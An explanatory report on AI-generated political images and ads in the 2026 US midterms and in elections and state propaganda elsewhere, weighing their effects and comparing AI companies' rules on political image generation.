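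Citizens for Sanity did not answer Tuquero's questions. Talarico's spokesperson said that Paxton and "special interests in DC" were distorting Talarico's likeness because they could not rely on facts.

During the general election campaign, Paxton released a video in which Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. After 20 seconds, a notice at the bottom of the screen said that AI had generated some of the video. Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes remarks Talarico did make, whereas Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both are partly right, because Talarico told the Texas legislature in 2021 that God is nonbinary and that science recognises six biological sexes, but he had not proposed a new Genesis.

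Talarico answered that he had tried to ban such deepfakes by law, and said of his opponents, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute thought the ad was an unnecessary risk for Paxton. She told Axios that he would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own, since people on the left and the right both distrust AI. That criticism seems fair, since the ad's best material was real, though a plain quotation from 2021 might have attracted very little attention.

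Paxton had trouble paying for attention. Sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas race between September 8 and 27, but Paxton himself spent almost nothing apart from about $800,000 coordinated with his party, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Outside groups supplied 82.5% of the total. A strange video that people share and reporters describe appeals to a candidate in that position.

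### What was false in each case

People call all of these ads deepfakes, but the false part may be the event, the voice, the setting or only the style.

| Case | What was real | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cornyn dances with Crockett | The two politicians | The event |
| Jon Ossoff talks about farms | His votes during a government shutdown | The voice and the words |
| Talarico reads his posts | The words | The voice and the performance |
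| Talarico lays out a welcome mat | Half of a remark | The setting |
| Spencer Pratt's comic-book videos | The candidate | The style |

The Ossoff ad is the most troubling of the five. In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for Ossoff's Senate seat in Georgia, released a video in which a lifelike AI-generated Ossoff says he has voted to keep the government shut down. The fake Ossoff adds that he has heard this hurts farmers but wouldn't know, because he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff had voted against Republican bills to fund the government, but he never made the remarks about farms. Collins's campaign defended the ad as a new way to get its message past hostile news media.

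A viewer could easily believe the Ossoff video, because politicians do record themselves talking to a camera and do say foolish things. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, people failed to spot an unremarkable fake far more often than a sensational one. The Ossoff video falls somewhere between the two, but it is much closer to ordinary politics than a video of a senator waltzing.

Ads that place an opponent next to an unpopular colleague may be even easier to believe. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found that AI had let Republicans show their opponents alongside "polarizing figures" such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Propaganda researchers call this technique transfer. A picture of two Democrats side by side looks so ordinary that few viewers would think to question it. Many such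 pairs have probably met, which would make the false image less misleading than the Ossoff ad, whose sponsor invented a statement.

Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles. He shared many fan-made AI videos in a comic-book style, FiftyPlusOne reports. Nobody mistakes a comic for news footage, but it can still imply something untrue about the hero's rivals. A count of ad spending would miss these videos, because fans made them and Pratt could reach people without buying ads.

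Democrats used obvious fantasy as well. Caldwell (2026), in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, describes a largely AI-made video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, boxes Trump. It comes from his campaign in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, during the run-up to the midterms. Like Cornyn's dance, the boxing match never happened, but Gottheimer invented a flattering scene about himself to illustrate his claim that he fights for people. The ad attributed no invented statements to Trump.

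How realistic an ad looks is therefore a poor guide to how misleading it is. Viewers who believe the March video of Talarico is real still come away with a correct idea of what he wrote. The welcome mat is absurd, but even viewers who recognise it as AI may conclude that he wanted no lock on the border. An AI disclaimer would correct the belief that the video is real, which does little harm, but not the false belief about his position on the border. For Ossoff, a disclaimer would help with both kinds of false belief, provided that viewers noticed it and understood that it applied to his words as well as his face.

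Cheap production also brought these methods into local politics. In February, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-generated ads attacking Governor Abigail Spanberger, The Express Tribune reports. She had taken office the month before and was not up for election, so a county committee would be very unlikely to have paid a studio to make the ads.

### Did the ads sway voters?

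Three weeks after the election, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans had suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot, although they had paid for most of the AI ads. Talarico, "one of the most deepfaked candidates" of the year, had been elected to the Senate.

It is tempting to treat the losses as proof that the ads failed. But an ad's effect is a comparison between what happened and something nobody saw:

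effect of the ads = Paxton's actual vote share − the share he would have won without the ads

Election returns alone can't show whether the AI ads helped or hurt Paxton. Suppose he lost with 47% of the vote, an invented figure. If he would have got 46.3% without the ads, they helped him by 0.7 points, about the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found for a presidential ad. If he would have got 47.7%, they hurt him by the same amount.

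Other factors worked against Paxton and could have hidden any small benefit from the ads. His party did badly across the country, and in late September *El País* reported that a growing number of Republicans thought his nomination was a mistake and expected to lose the seat.

The election result is weak evidence that AI ads don't work, because the same reasoning would also count against ordinary ads. According to the Wesleyan figures, sponsors spent about $185 million on ads in the Texas race between September 28 and October 25, and only 30% of that supported Talarico, who won. Few campaign managers would conclude from this that television ads are useless.

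The year's results were also mixed, so counting only the wins or only the losses could support opposite conclusions about whether AI imagery helps candidates. Paxton used AI against Cornyn and won, then used it against Talarico and lost. In northern Kentucky, deepfake ads attacked both Representative Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein, his challenger in the Republican primary, according to a Louisville Public Media headline in May. One of them was bound to lose, and Massie did, but Gallrein had Trump's endorsement, and the two sides and their allies spent $33 million, nearly a third of it in the final week.

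Comparing many races would give only limited evidence of whether AI ads work, because sponsors choose where to use them. If sponsors use AI most against strong opponents, or if desperate candidates are quicker to try it, the ads will seem to fail or backfire even where they gain votes. A fair test would have to assign the ads at random. A sponsor could show an AI ad in some neighbourhoods, a conventional ad with the same message in others, and no ad in a third group, then compare the votes. Including the conventional ad would show whether AI made a difference or the message would have worked just as well with an actor.

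Such a test should measure more than persuasion. Before the election, Brumfiel (2026) noted in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether AI ads would turn out voters. An attack could also anger the target's supporters into voting. FiftyPlusOne argues that the aim is often to go viral, in which case the sponsor may have succeeded before anyone voted. Ridout warns that candidates may spend time rebutting false stories instead of discussing their plans, and Talarico did have to explain that he hadn't said what voters had watched him appear to say.

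AI ads probably didn't have a large effect on the national result. They made up 2% or 3% of ad spending, and ads of every kind usually have small effects in experiments. A close race with a lot of AI advertising could be an exception, but nobody has yet shown that there was one.

Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning to use AI and have a lot left to try. Even an AI ad that performs no better than a filmed one can be worth making if it is cheaper or ready sooner, since the airtime costs the same for both.

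## How have AI images been used in other elections and in state propaganda?

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The call seemed to confirm predictions that 2024, the biggest election year in history, would bring the first "AI election". Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described the nightmare as a "bombshell" fake around election day, but he was more worried about the gradual effect of many openly artificial memes. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* reported that no such bombshell appeared. Since then, most of the political AI images that researchers and journalists have recorded look openly artificial, and governments have begun making and sharing many of them.

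### The 2024 elections

Many of the best-known AI images and videos from the 2024 elections were openly artificial. In Indonesia, the deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed the party's candidates. Viewers knew he was dead, so the video implied only that the party carried on his work. In India, people forwarded AI memes on WhatsApp, including one that showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as a stupid thief imagining the money he would steal. A trader in Jaipur said he liked these memes but had already decided how to vote. Sahid SK, an Indian artist who works with AI, chose to make memes because candidates were less likely to sue him over a joke than over a realistic fake.

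In the United States, Trump posted a cartoonish picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him, although she had not. After he falsely said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, large numbers of AI pictures of animal abuse appeared online. The pictures illustrated a story that was already spreading, which researchers interviewed for *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) thought was typical of the AI content that got the most attention.

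They also thought that people who wanted to mislead voters had little need for AI. Text posts and real footage out of context worked well enough, and Trump could repeat a false claim to millions in a speech. A Russian network hired an actor to play a woman who said Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and the fact-checkers could count only the fakes they recognised. But journalists and researchers were watching all year for a major AI fake, so they would probably have noticed one.

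In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what AI images were used for in 239,526 images from Instagram posts about the US election, dated April 5 to August 9. They used software to identify memes, AI images and the party each caption supported or attacked. About 5% of the images were AI-made. Memes made up 10% of the posts, and 15% of the memes were AI-made. Memes drew more likes and comments than other posts, while AI images drew fewer. AI-made memes did somewhat better than those two effects combined would predict.

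Chang and colleagues conclude that Democrats used AI more to support their own side and Republicans used it more to attack the other side. The Republican difference is fairly clear, with an AI share of 15.5% in attacks on Democrats and 11% in support for Republicans. The Democratic shares were closer, at 16% in support and 14% in attacks, and that difference may be due to labeling errors, since the software's labels were right only 85% to 92% of the time. The data also leave out the last three months of the campaign, because Meta closed the tool that supplied them.

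In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 12% of images on X during the same election were AI-generated. They used GPT-4o to classify each picture. It did very well on a test set that was half AI images, but if it wrongly flagged even 4% of real pictures on X, about three in ten of its flags there were false and the true share was nearer 9%. One in ten of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

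### Canada, Ireland, Germany and Hungary

The most thorough count for a later election comes from Canada, which voted on April 28, 2025. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector on 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and flagged 5.9% as AI-made. On X the share was 7.9%, but the flagged posts received 0.5% of the views. Harmful political images, such as defamatory or conspiratorial ones, received 0.1%.

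Just under half of the AI images (49.4%) were benign or non-political, although the paper's abstract says most were. The paper also reports that right-leaning accounts posted AI images more than twice as often as left-leaning ones (9.2% against 3.9%). Much of that gap arises because most of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. After six months, 13.8% of the AI posts on X had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of other posts, so there is no sign that the platform targeted AI posts for removal.

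In Canada, fabricated pictures that looked like news were less common but got more views than most other political AI images. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, an AI video made to look like a television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed it. Demény, Krekó and colleagues write in *Synthetic Influence* (2026) that the video confused many of her supporters and that her popularity fell from 44% to 40% by the day before the vote. But those figures come from different polls, and the newspaper they cite for the 40% figure reported that she had extended her lead. She won with 63% of first-preference votes.

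A similar fake video appeared in Argentina in May 2025, on the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires. It appeared to show former president Mauricio Macri saying that his party had withdrawn its leading candidate. The city's electoral court ordered X to take the video down. Both videos made simple factual claims that were easy to disprove, but there was little time to correct them because they would matter for only a few days.

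The far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) used AI differently in Germany's February 2025 election. Its videos contrasted immigrants, presented as criminals, with idealised blond, blue-eyed Germans. Its co-leader, Alice Weidel, shared one, asking whether people remembered how beautiful Germany used to be, and it got more than 730,000 views. Viewers can understand the implicit claim that immigrants spoiled the country even if they know the people in the videos aren't real. A fact-checker can show that these people don't exist, but has no specific event to disprove.

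Before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies were the main makers of AI campaign images and videos. Fidesz used them to depict the horrors of war and to show Orbán's challenger, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine and the European Union. Fidesz and its allies also claimed that Magyar's party, Tisza, planned austerity and a tax on pets. *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that a court ruled the austerity claims false, but a tabloid repeating the invented promises still went to every household. Among opposition parties, only the Democratic Coalition seems to have used AI videos extensively.

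The videos still ran as paid ads after Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertising in the EU. The platforms' filters often failed to recognise them as political, and when a platform removed an ad, the advertiser relaunched it. The Sun Malaysia reported in October 2025 that one pro-Orbán group, the National Resistance Movement, had spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube promotion since mid-June. On TikTok, Lee and Roache (2026) of the company NewsGuard found 34 anonymous accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos against Magyar, some with talking animals and some in the form of news reports. These had about 10 million views, roughly equal to Hungary's population.

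In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, 73% said they had come across AI-made videos on social media. Of those, 37% said one had fooled them at some point, or about 27% of all adults. Fidesz still lost, and Krekó and colleagues suggest that one reason is the public's dislike of AI in politics, since 90% of respondents called its use entirely unacceptable. This is doubtful because in American experiments, people who disapproved of a party's deceptive use of AI did not like the party much less. Krekó and colleagues also give reasons that seem stronger. Voters trusted Orbán's challenger more than him, and the challenger talked about health care, education and corruption.

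The research institute Political Capital found that Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms but attracted less engagement. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Despite the many pictures of war, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

### Images from the White House

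*The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) counted 36 AI posts on Donald Trump's Truth Social account between January and October 2025. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three were about issues. The most shared post, with 19,400 reposts, showed the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries with a sombrero and a moustache, and made Chuck Schumer appear to say that nobody likes Democrats.

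Trump then posted AI content more often. A *Financial Times* analysis in The Irish Times (2026) found at least 75 AI posts among the more than 2,700 he made between January and late May 2026, 57 of them in the first three weeks of May. On May 9, he posted a picture of himself watching burning warships through binoculars and, nine seconds later, a caricature of Governor JB Pritzker among piles of fast food. One Sunday in July, he posted more than 40 AI images within hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026).

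The Trump administration has shared realistic altered pictures as well as obviously fake ones, such as those of Trump as a pope and a Jedi. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer whom federal agents had arrested. It showed her in tears, but she looked composed in the original. The White House responded to criticism by saying that the memes would continue. David Rand, a persuasion researcher, said in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) that calling the picture a meme seemed like "an attempt to cast it as a joke". In September, Trump posted a photograph of himself greeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that both first ladies seem to have been edited out.

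Trump has also used AI as an excuse. In September 2025, he dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window as AI-generated, although an official had told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and AI imagery about it reached much larger audiences than the imagery from any election described here. Iranian embassies and officials used AI imagery mostly for mockery. After Trump posted a picture that seemed to show him as Jesus, the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan shared an AI video of Jesus slapping him into a pit of fire. Pro-Iran groups also made long Lego-style animations. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) describes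 one in which an Iranian man grills four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab.

Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, tracked about 150 official Iranian accounts on X for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The accounts posted about 10,500 times and got 55 million views in the 50 days before the war, then posted about 40,000 times and got 896 million views in its first 50 days. Views per post rose from about 5,200 to 22,400, so more frequent posting explains only part of the growth. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain the increase and that the jokes improved Iran's image. The first claim is plausible, but they had no comparison with a similar government that went to war without the jokes. View counts can't support the second claim, because people also view posts they dislike.

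The White House answered with videos that combined footage of real air strikes with clips from films and video games. Its press secretary said the videos had received more than 2 billion impressions in a few days, a figure that nobody outside the White House has audited. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* calls this material AI-generated, but an ordinary video editor could have made the clips it describes.

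Some of the war imagery was meant to deceive. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of about 20 accounts each, many of which posed as news outlets. They shared unlabelled AI footage of captured American soldiers and downed jets. ISD concludes that the campaign set out to amuse people rather than deceive them, which fits the Lego clips but hardly fits this footage. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* reports that the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted an AI-made satellite picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar.

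The published figures measure very different things:

| What was counted | Reach |
|---|---|
| All posts by about 150 official Iranian accounts, 50 days | 896 million views |
| All posts by 41 accounts in the two pro-Iran networks, one month | More than 1.1 billion views |
| White House war videos, a few days, by its own count | More than 2 billion impressions |
| AI video of Jesus slapping Trump | 24.1 million views |
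| AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, labelled as AI | More than 11 million views |
| AI satellite picture of the radar | Almost 1 million views |

Only the last three rows are specifically about AI images. One of the two networks' most viewed posts, with more than 16 million views, was just a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives another count for Iranian missions, of nearly 600 million views up to May 10. This count is lower mainly because it covers 98 embassy and consulate accounts and leaves out ministers' accounts.

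Fakes also made it easier to deny real deaths. After a US strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred children, AI pictures circulated beside authentic ones. Iranian opposition and diaspora accounts dismissed verified photographs of the victims as AI, claiming, for example, that the lighting was too good. Brookings reports that some amateur investigators used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images. The doubt helped the United States, although its government had not made the fakes.

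### Covert operations

The Iranian embassies posted their jokes under their own names, but people running covert operations hide who they are, and usually a platform, an AI company or a research group exposes them. Before Germany's 2025 election, about 700 fake profiles spread AI-made images and videos of Friedrich Merz, who later became chancellor, as part of a Russian-backed campaign. In December 2025, the German government summoned Russia's ambassador and accused a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 of trying to influence the election. Analysts gave the same name to the network behind the staged hit-and-run story about Harris.

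Most such operations have had a modest documented reach. In Hungary, several disinformation campaigns were linked to known Russian groups, but they reached far fewer people than domestic disinformation, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026). The ruling party already had its own media and advertising budget, so a foreign government could add little.

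AI may help covert operators more with text than with pictures. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of them. Readers had a reason to believe those stories because an editor appeared to have approved them, while a striking picture from an anonymous account has no such approval. OpenAI could find this operation because the operatives used its service rather than a downloaded model.

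### Deceiving, mocking and flooding

Political AI images can deceive people about facts, like the withdrawal video in Ireland. They can also mock or glorify someone in an obviously artificial style, like most of Trump's. Their makers can also flood a platform with them to try to dominate attention through quantity. This last use overlaps with the other two, because a flood can consist of jokes or fakes.

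Mockery and glorification are the most common uses of AI images in the public record. Tuquero reported in 2024 that satire was the largest category in a database of political deepfakes built by Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University, ahead of attempts to damage reputations. Trump's posts and the Iranian embassies' most successful ones fit the same pattern. Deception is less common, but each deceptive image can matter more, as the view counts for fabricated pictures in Canada suggest. Flooding is harder to count, and Hungary's election gives little reason to think it works on its own.

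The way an image is used can also change as people share it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, describes footage that was first presented as AI-generated. People later shared it as an authentic recording, and national television broadcast it. A database that records only the first post would list such footage as harmless.

### What collections of incidents miss

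Like the count of midterm ads, a collection of incidents favours conspicuous fakes. Suppose 300 obvious AI images and 100 deceptive ones circulate in a campaign, and collectors find 60% of the obvious images and 20% of the deceptive ones. The database will contain 180 obvious images and 20 deceptive ones, a ratio of nine to one, when the true ratio is three to one. Fact-checkers introduce the opposite bias, because they look for false claims and ignore most jokes. Satire's lead in the Purdue data is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

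Collectors also depend on what journalists cover and on the languages they read. An image of an American candidate may get several fact-checks in English within a day, while one with text in a Sudanese dialect may get none. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists incidents from several countries, including a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. Chinese authorities detained the publisher even though the video carried an AI label. But a list of examples can't show whether such fakes are more common in China than in Canada, because it may only reflect where the police announce their cases.

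Sampling posts, as the Canadian researchers did, does not depend on news coverage. But it works only on platforms that let researchers collect data, and the Canadian researchers' detector missed 22% of the AI images in a test. Neither method covers private groups like the ones where the Jaipur trader got his memes. Zeve Sanderson of New York University said after the 2024 elections that nobody yet had a "really good, rigorous sense" of who was using generative AI at scale and for what.

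Surveys can include people who get political images in private, but they miss any fakes that the respondents still believe.

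## What do AI companies tell their models to decline, and do the models comply?

A company that runs an image generator can stop a false picture before anyone sees it, and most large AI companies have written rules for doing so. The companies broadly agree that nobody should use their models to give voters a false polling date, but they disagree about whether a campaign may use them to make an ordinary poster. In tests up to October 2026, chatbots mostly rejected false election claims put to them in words, while image generators were much less likely to refuse to illustrate such claims.

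Companies publish these rules in several kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model itself should behave. A system card, released with a new model, describes the filters around the model and how they performed in tests. A request can therefore break a usage policy without the model refusing it.

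### Who may campaign with a model

OpenAI is among the strictest companies on campaigning. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from using its services for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). Customers also may not defame or defraud anyone, or use a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

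OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows the ban on campaigning to "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The advocacy can be direct or implied, so an ad like "Daisy", which never mentions Goldwater, would still count. OpenAI gives no number at which messages become scaled, but it advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a process that produces or adapts messages in bulk or distributes them automatically. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT for internal memos, speeches that a person will deliver and brainstorming slogans. They may not use it to make separate versions of an ad for different groups of voters, even if someone reviews every version.

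Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy instead banned impersonating people without disclosure and making misleading claims about democratic processes, but only if the user meant to deceive. It had no general ban on campaign material, and it allowed exceptions for artistic and educational work. Anthropic, whose Claude models read images, moved in a similar direction in September 2025. It dropped a broad ban on campaign content but kept its bans on deceiving voters and on targeting them individually.

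Midjourney's terms forbid images for political campaigns and attempts to influence an election. xAI's January 2025 policy relied on general bans, such as those on fraud and defamation. Ahmed reports that when researchers tested xAI's chatbot Grok in 2026, it responded, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Chatbots can be wrong about their own rules, but this answer fits the policy. Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models prohibit disinformation and impersonation, and in November 2023 Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative advertising tools.

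Makers of open-weight image generators can only set licence conditions on how people use them. Black Forest Labs' 2024 licence for FLUX.1 [dev] banned spreading verifiably false information to harm others and running large-scale disinformation campaigns. Alibaba released Qwen-Image under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the model.

All of these rules except OpenAI's date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have revised them since. OpenAI has changed its policy five times since the start of 2023.

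### Five requests

To show how the rules differ, the table applies three companies' rules literally to five hypothetical requests: a poster supporting a tax policy, a cartoon of a senator, a realistic photograph of the senator taking a bribe that never happened, a video of a synthetic senator reading the real senator's posts, and a notice with a false polling date.

| Request | OpenAI | Google | Midjourney |
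|---|---|---|---|
| Tax poster | Allowed, unless it is for lobbying or part of a scaled campaign | Allowed | Not for a campaign |
| Cartoon of the senator | Allowed, with the same limits | Allowed | Not for a campaign |
| Photograph of the invented bribe | Prohibited | Prohibited if meant to deceive | Prohibited if meant to sway an election |
| Synthetic senator reads real posts | Prohibited if viewers could take it for real | Allowed with clear disclosure | Not for a campaign |
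| False polling date | Prohibited | Prohibited if meant to deceive | Prohibited |

Whether the tax poster is allowed depends on its use. A tax policy is neither a candidate nor a party, so under OpenAI's help page a student can make one poster for a bedroom wall. The same drawing breaks the rules if the tax is on the ballot and a campaign wants a different poster for every neighbourhood, even though the model receives a request for one picture in both cases.

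The cartoon should be the easiest of the five, because nobody will mistake it for a photograph. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to keep room for "illustrations and social commentary". But its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists religious satire among the things the company's filters should guard against, along with compromising depictions of real people.

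The bribery photograph breaks OpenAI's rules on likeness and probably those on defamation and deceit. Whether it breaks Google's policy depends on its purpose. A film-maker could want the same photograph as a prop, and a model has only the user's word for it. Rules about intent are fairer to honest users, but dishonest users can get around them by lying.

Companies' rules differ most on the Republican video of a synthetic Talarico. The video used his real words, so any deception lay in the voice and performance. OpenAI's likeness rule also covers that kind of deception if viewers could think he had recorded the video. A clear disclaimer might fix that, but an official campaign that ran the video widely would still break OpenAI's campaigning rule. Disclosure would have been enough under Google's 2024 policy.

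Every company's rules cover the false polling date, but it may be the hardest request to recognise. Unlike the bribery photograph, which looks suspicious by itself, a notice that polls open on November 4 looks like any other notice, and the model needs the correct date to detect the problem. OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, which could help if the image filters use it too. If the user has simply got the date wrong, a correction would also be more helpful than a refusal.

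### Selling things and reading faces

The companies restrict commercial persuasion much less than political persuasion. OpenAI's policy prohibits deceit, scams and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and Google's prohibits fraud and misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health and finance. Both allow an attractive picture of a water bottle. A picture of steam rising from the bottle would be deceitful if the seller knows it doesn't keep drinks hot, but the model can't test the bottle. A request for before-and-after pictures of a face cream at least gives the model a warning sign, because the person who supposedly used the cream doesn't exist.

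OpenAI also lets advertisers tailor pictures to different shoppers, which it forbids for voters. A bottle company can order one picture for cyclists and another for office workers. But OpenAI forbids the company to use its models to classify individuals by personal traits or infer sensitive attributes, so inferring shoppers' religion from their profile photographs to choose which advertisement to show them would break the rules.

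The same policy limits how people may use the models to interpret pictures. OpenAI prohibits facial recognition databases without people's consent, and real-time biometric identification in public places. Anthropic's documentation for developers adds that Claude should not name a person from their face. These rules protect a protester photographed in a crowd. They also make the models less useful against deepfakes, because a model has to recognise a senator to tell a voter whether a picture really shows him. Claude declines to name a senator from his face even in a picture that another company's generator will draw from his name. A model can take the name from a caption or name badge, but a forger can write those too.

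### Why OpenAI began to draw public figures

Before the 2024 elections, some companies tried to stop their image generators from depicting politicians at all. OpenAI announced in January 2024 that DALL·E, its generator at the time, had guardrails to decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. OpenAI also removed elected officials' names from some prompts before DALL·E received them. NewsGuard confirmed in August 2024 that Midjourney blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

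The blocks were incomplete. Before that year's European Parliament elections, Kayser-Bril found that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had recently announced (*Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). Blocking images of real people also prevents a teacher from generating a picture of a president for a history lesson.

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI put a new image generator into GPT-4o that could also transform pictures users uploaded to ChatGPT. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the company said it would no longer try to block every picture of an adult public figure. Instead, it would block specific kinds of harmful images, such as sexual or hateful ones, and let public figures opt out of being depicted. OpenAI argued that this would allow useful educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

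Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a more general defence that week, arguing that staff at an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create. She also argued that a list of protected people would require staff to judge who was important enough to include. An opt-out lets people decide for themselves whether to be protected.

The opt-out works better for some people than for others. A senator has staff who can file the request, but a candidate for a school board may learn about the opt-out only after a fake appears. Someone else has to make the request for a person who has died. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app Sora after his estate complained about disrespectful clips.

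The generators have also improved since OpenAI made this decision. OpenAI warned in its April 2026 system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, and again in the card for version 2.5, that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing political deepfakes. In October, it responded by announcing that ChatGPT would use a cartoon style for pictures of election interference and scenes that may discourage voting. This seems a sensible compromise for someone illustrating an article about ballot fraud. However, the announcement covers only those two subjects, so it doesn't apply to a picture of a senator taking a bribe.

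### Should a model refuse to persuade?

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign material covers honest posters as well as false ones. The company says the ban is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. Another reason, in January 2024, was that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

Experiments since then have found large effects mainly in conversations with chatbots, and only when people had agreed to discuss politics. The evidence for OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots that talk to voters is therefore much stronger than for its ban on campaign pictures.

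A generator lets one person produce a thousand versions of a picture, and supporters of a ban can reply that this scale matters more than the effect of any one picture. But showing the versions costs far more than making them, so the platform that sells the views is in a better position to set limits than the company that runs the generator.

A strict ban would hurt small campaigns more than large ones. A candidate for county office who can't afford a designer gains a lot from a free poster, while a national campaign that ChatGPT turns away can hire an agency or run an open-weight model. But a rich campaign gains more from automation, because only it can afford to show all the versions. These points favour limiting bulk production while allowing single posters, which is roughly OpenAI's position.

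Another objection is that refusals limit free expression. People in a democracy routinely argue about taxes, and it would be strange for a tool to help them make wedding invitations but not those arguments. One reply is that a private company has no duty to make everyone's posters, and people can still make their own by hand. That reply was stronger when image generators were new. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so the company's choices affect much of what people can easily say in pictures.

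One advantage of banning all campaigning, rather than only deception, is that the company doesn't have to decide whose claims are true. The ad that showed Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border left out the other half of his remark, about a lock on the door. Under a rule against deception, the model or whoever writes its rules would have to decide whether that omission was a lie or just hard campaigning. If mistakes in those decisions hurt one party more often, that party would have a legitimate complaint.

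But a company that bans politics has to decide what counts as politics. An oil company's picture of a clean river is advertising, while an environmental group's picture of a dirty one, sent to legislators before a vote, looks like lobbying. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on method, and commits to not allowing "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from an earlier version specifically against targeted manipulation of political views. A rule about method treats all sides alike, though people will disagree about where targeting becomes manipulation.

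A company that makes an image generator can reasonably refuse to produce a photograph of an invented bribe, even if courts and social media platforms judge deception the same way whatever tool produced it. Some critics want that single standard to replace special rules for AI. The 2024 elections give them a good argument, because many of the viral fakes PolitiFact examined were authentic recordings that someone had deceptively edited without AI. The bribery photograph would also be just as defamatory if the forger had hired actors. But the standard is mainly useful to courts and platforms, which deal with pictures after publication. The company can act earlier, though only on its own tool.

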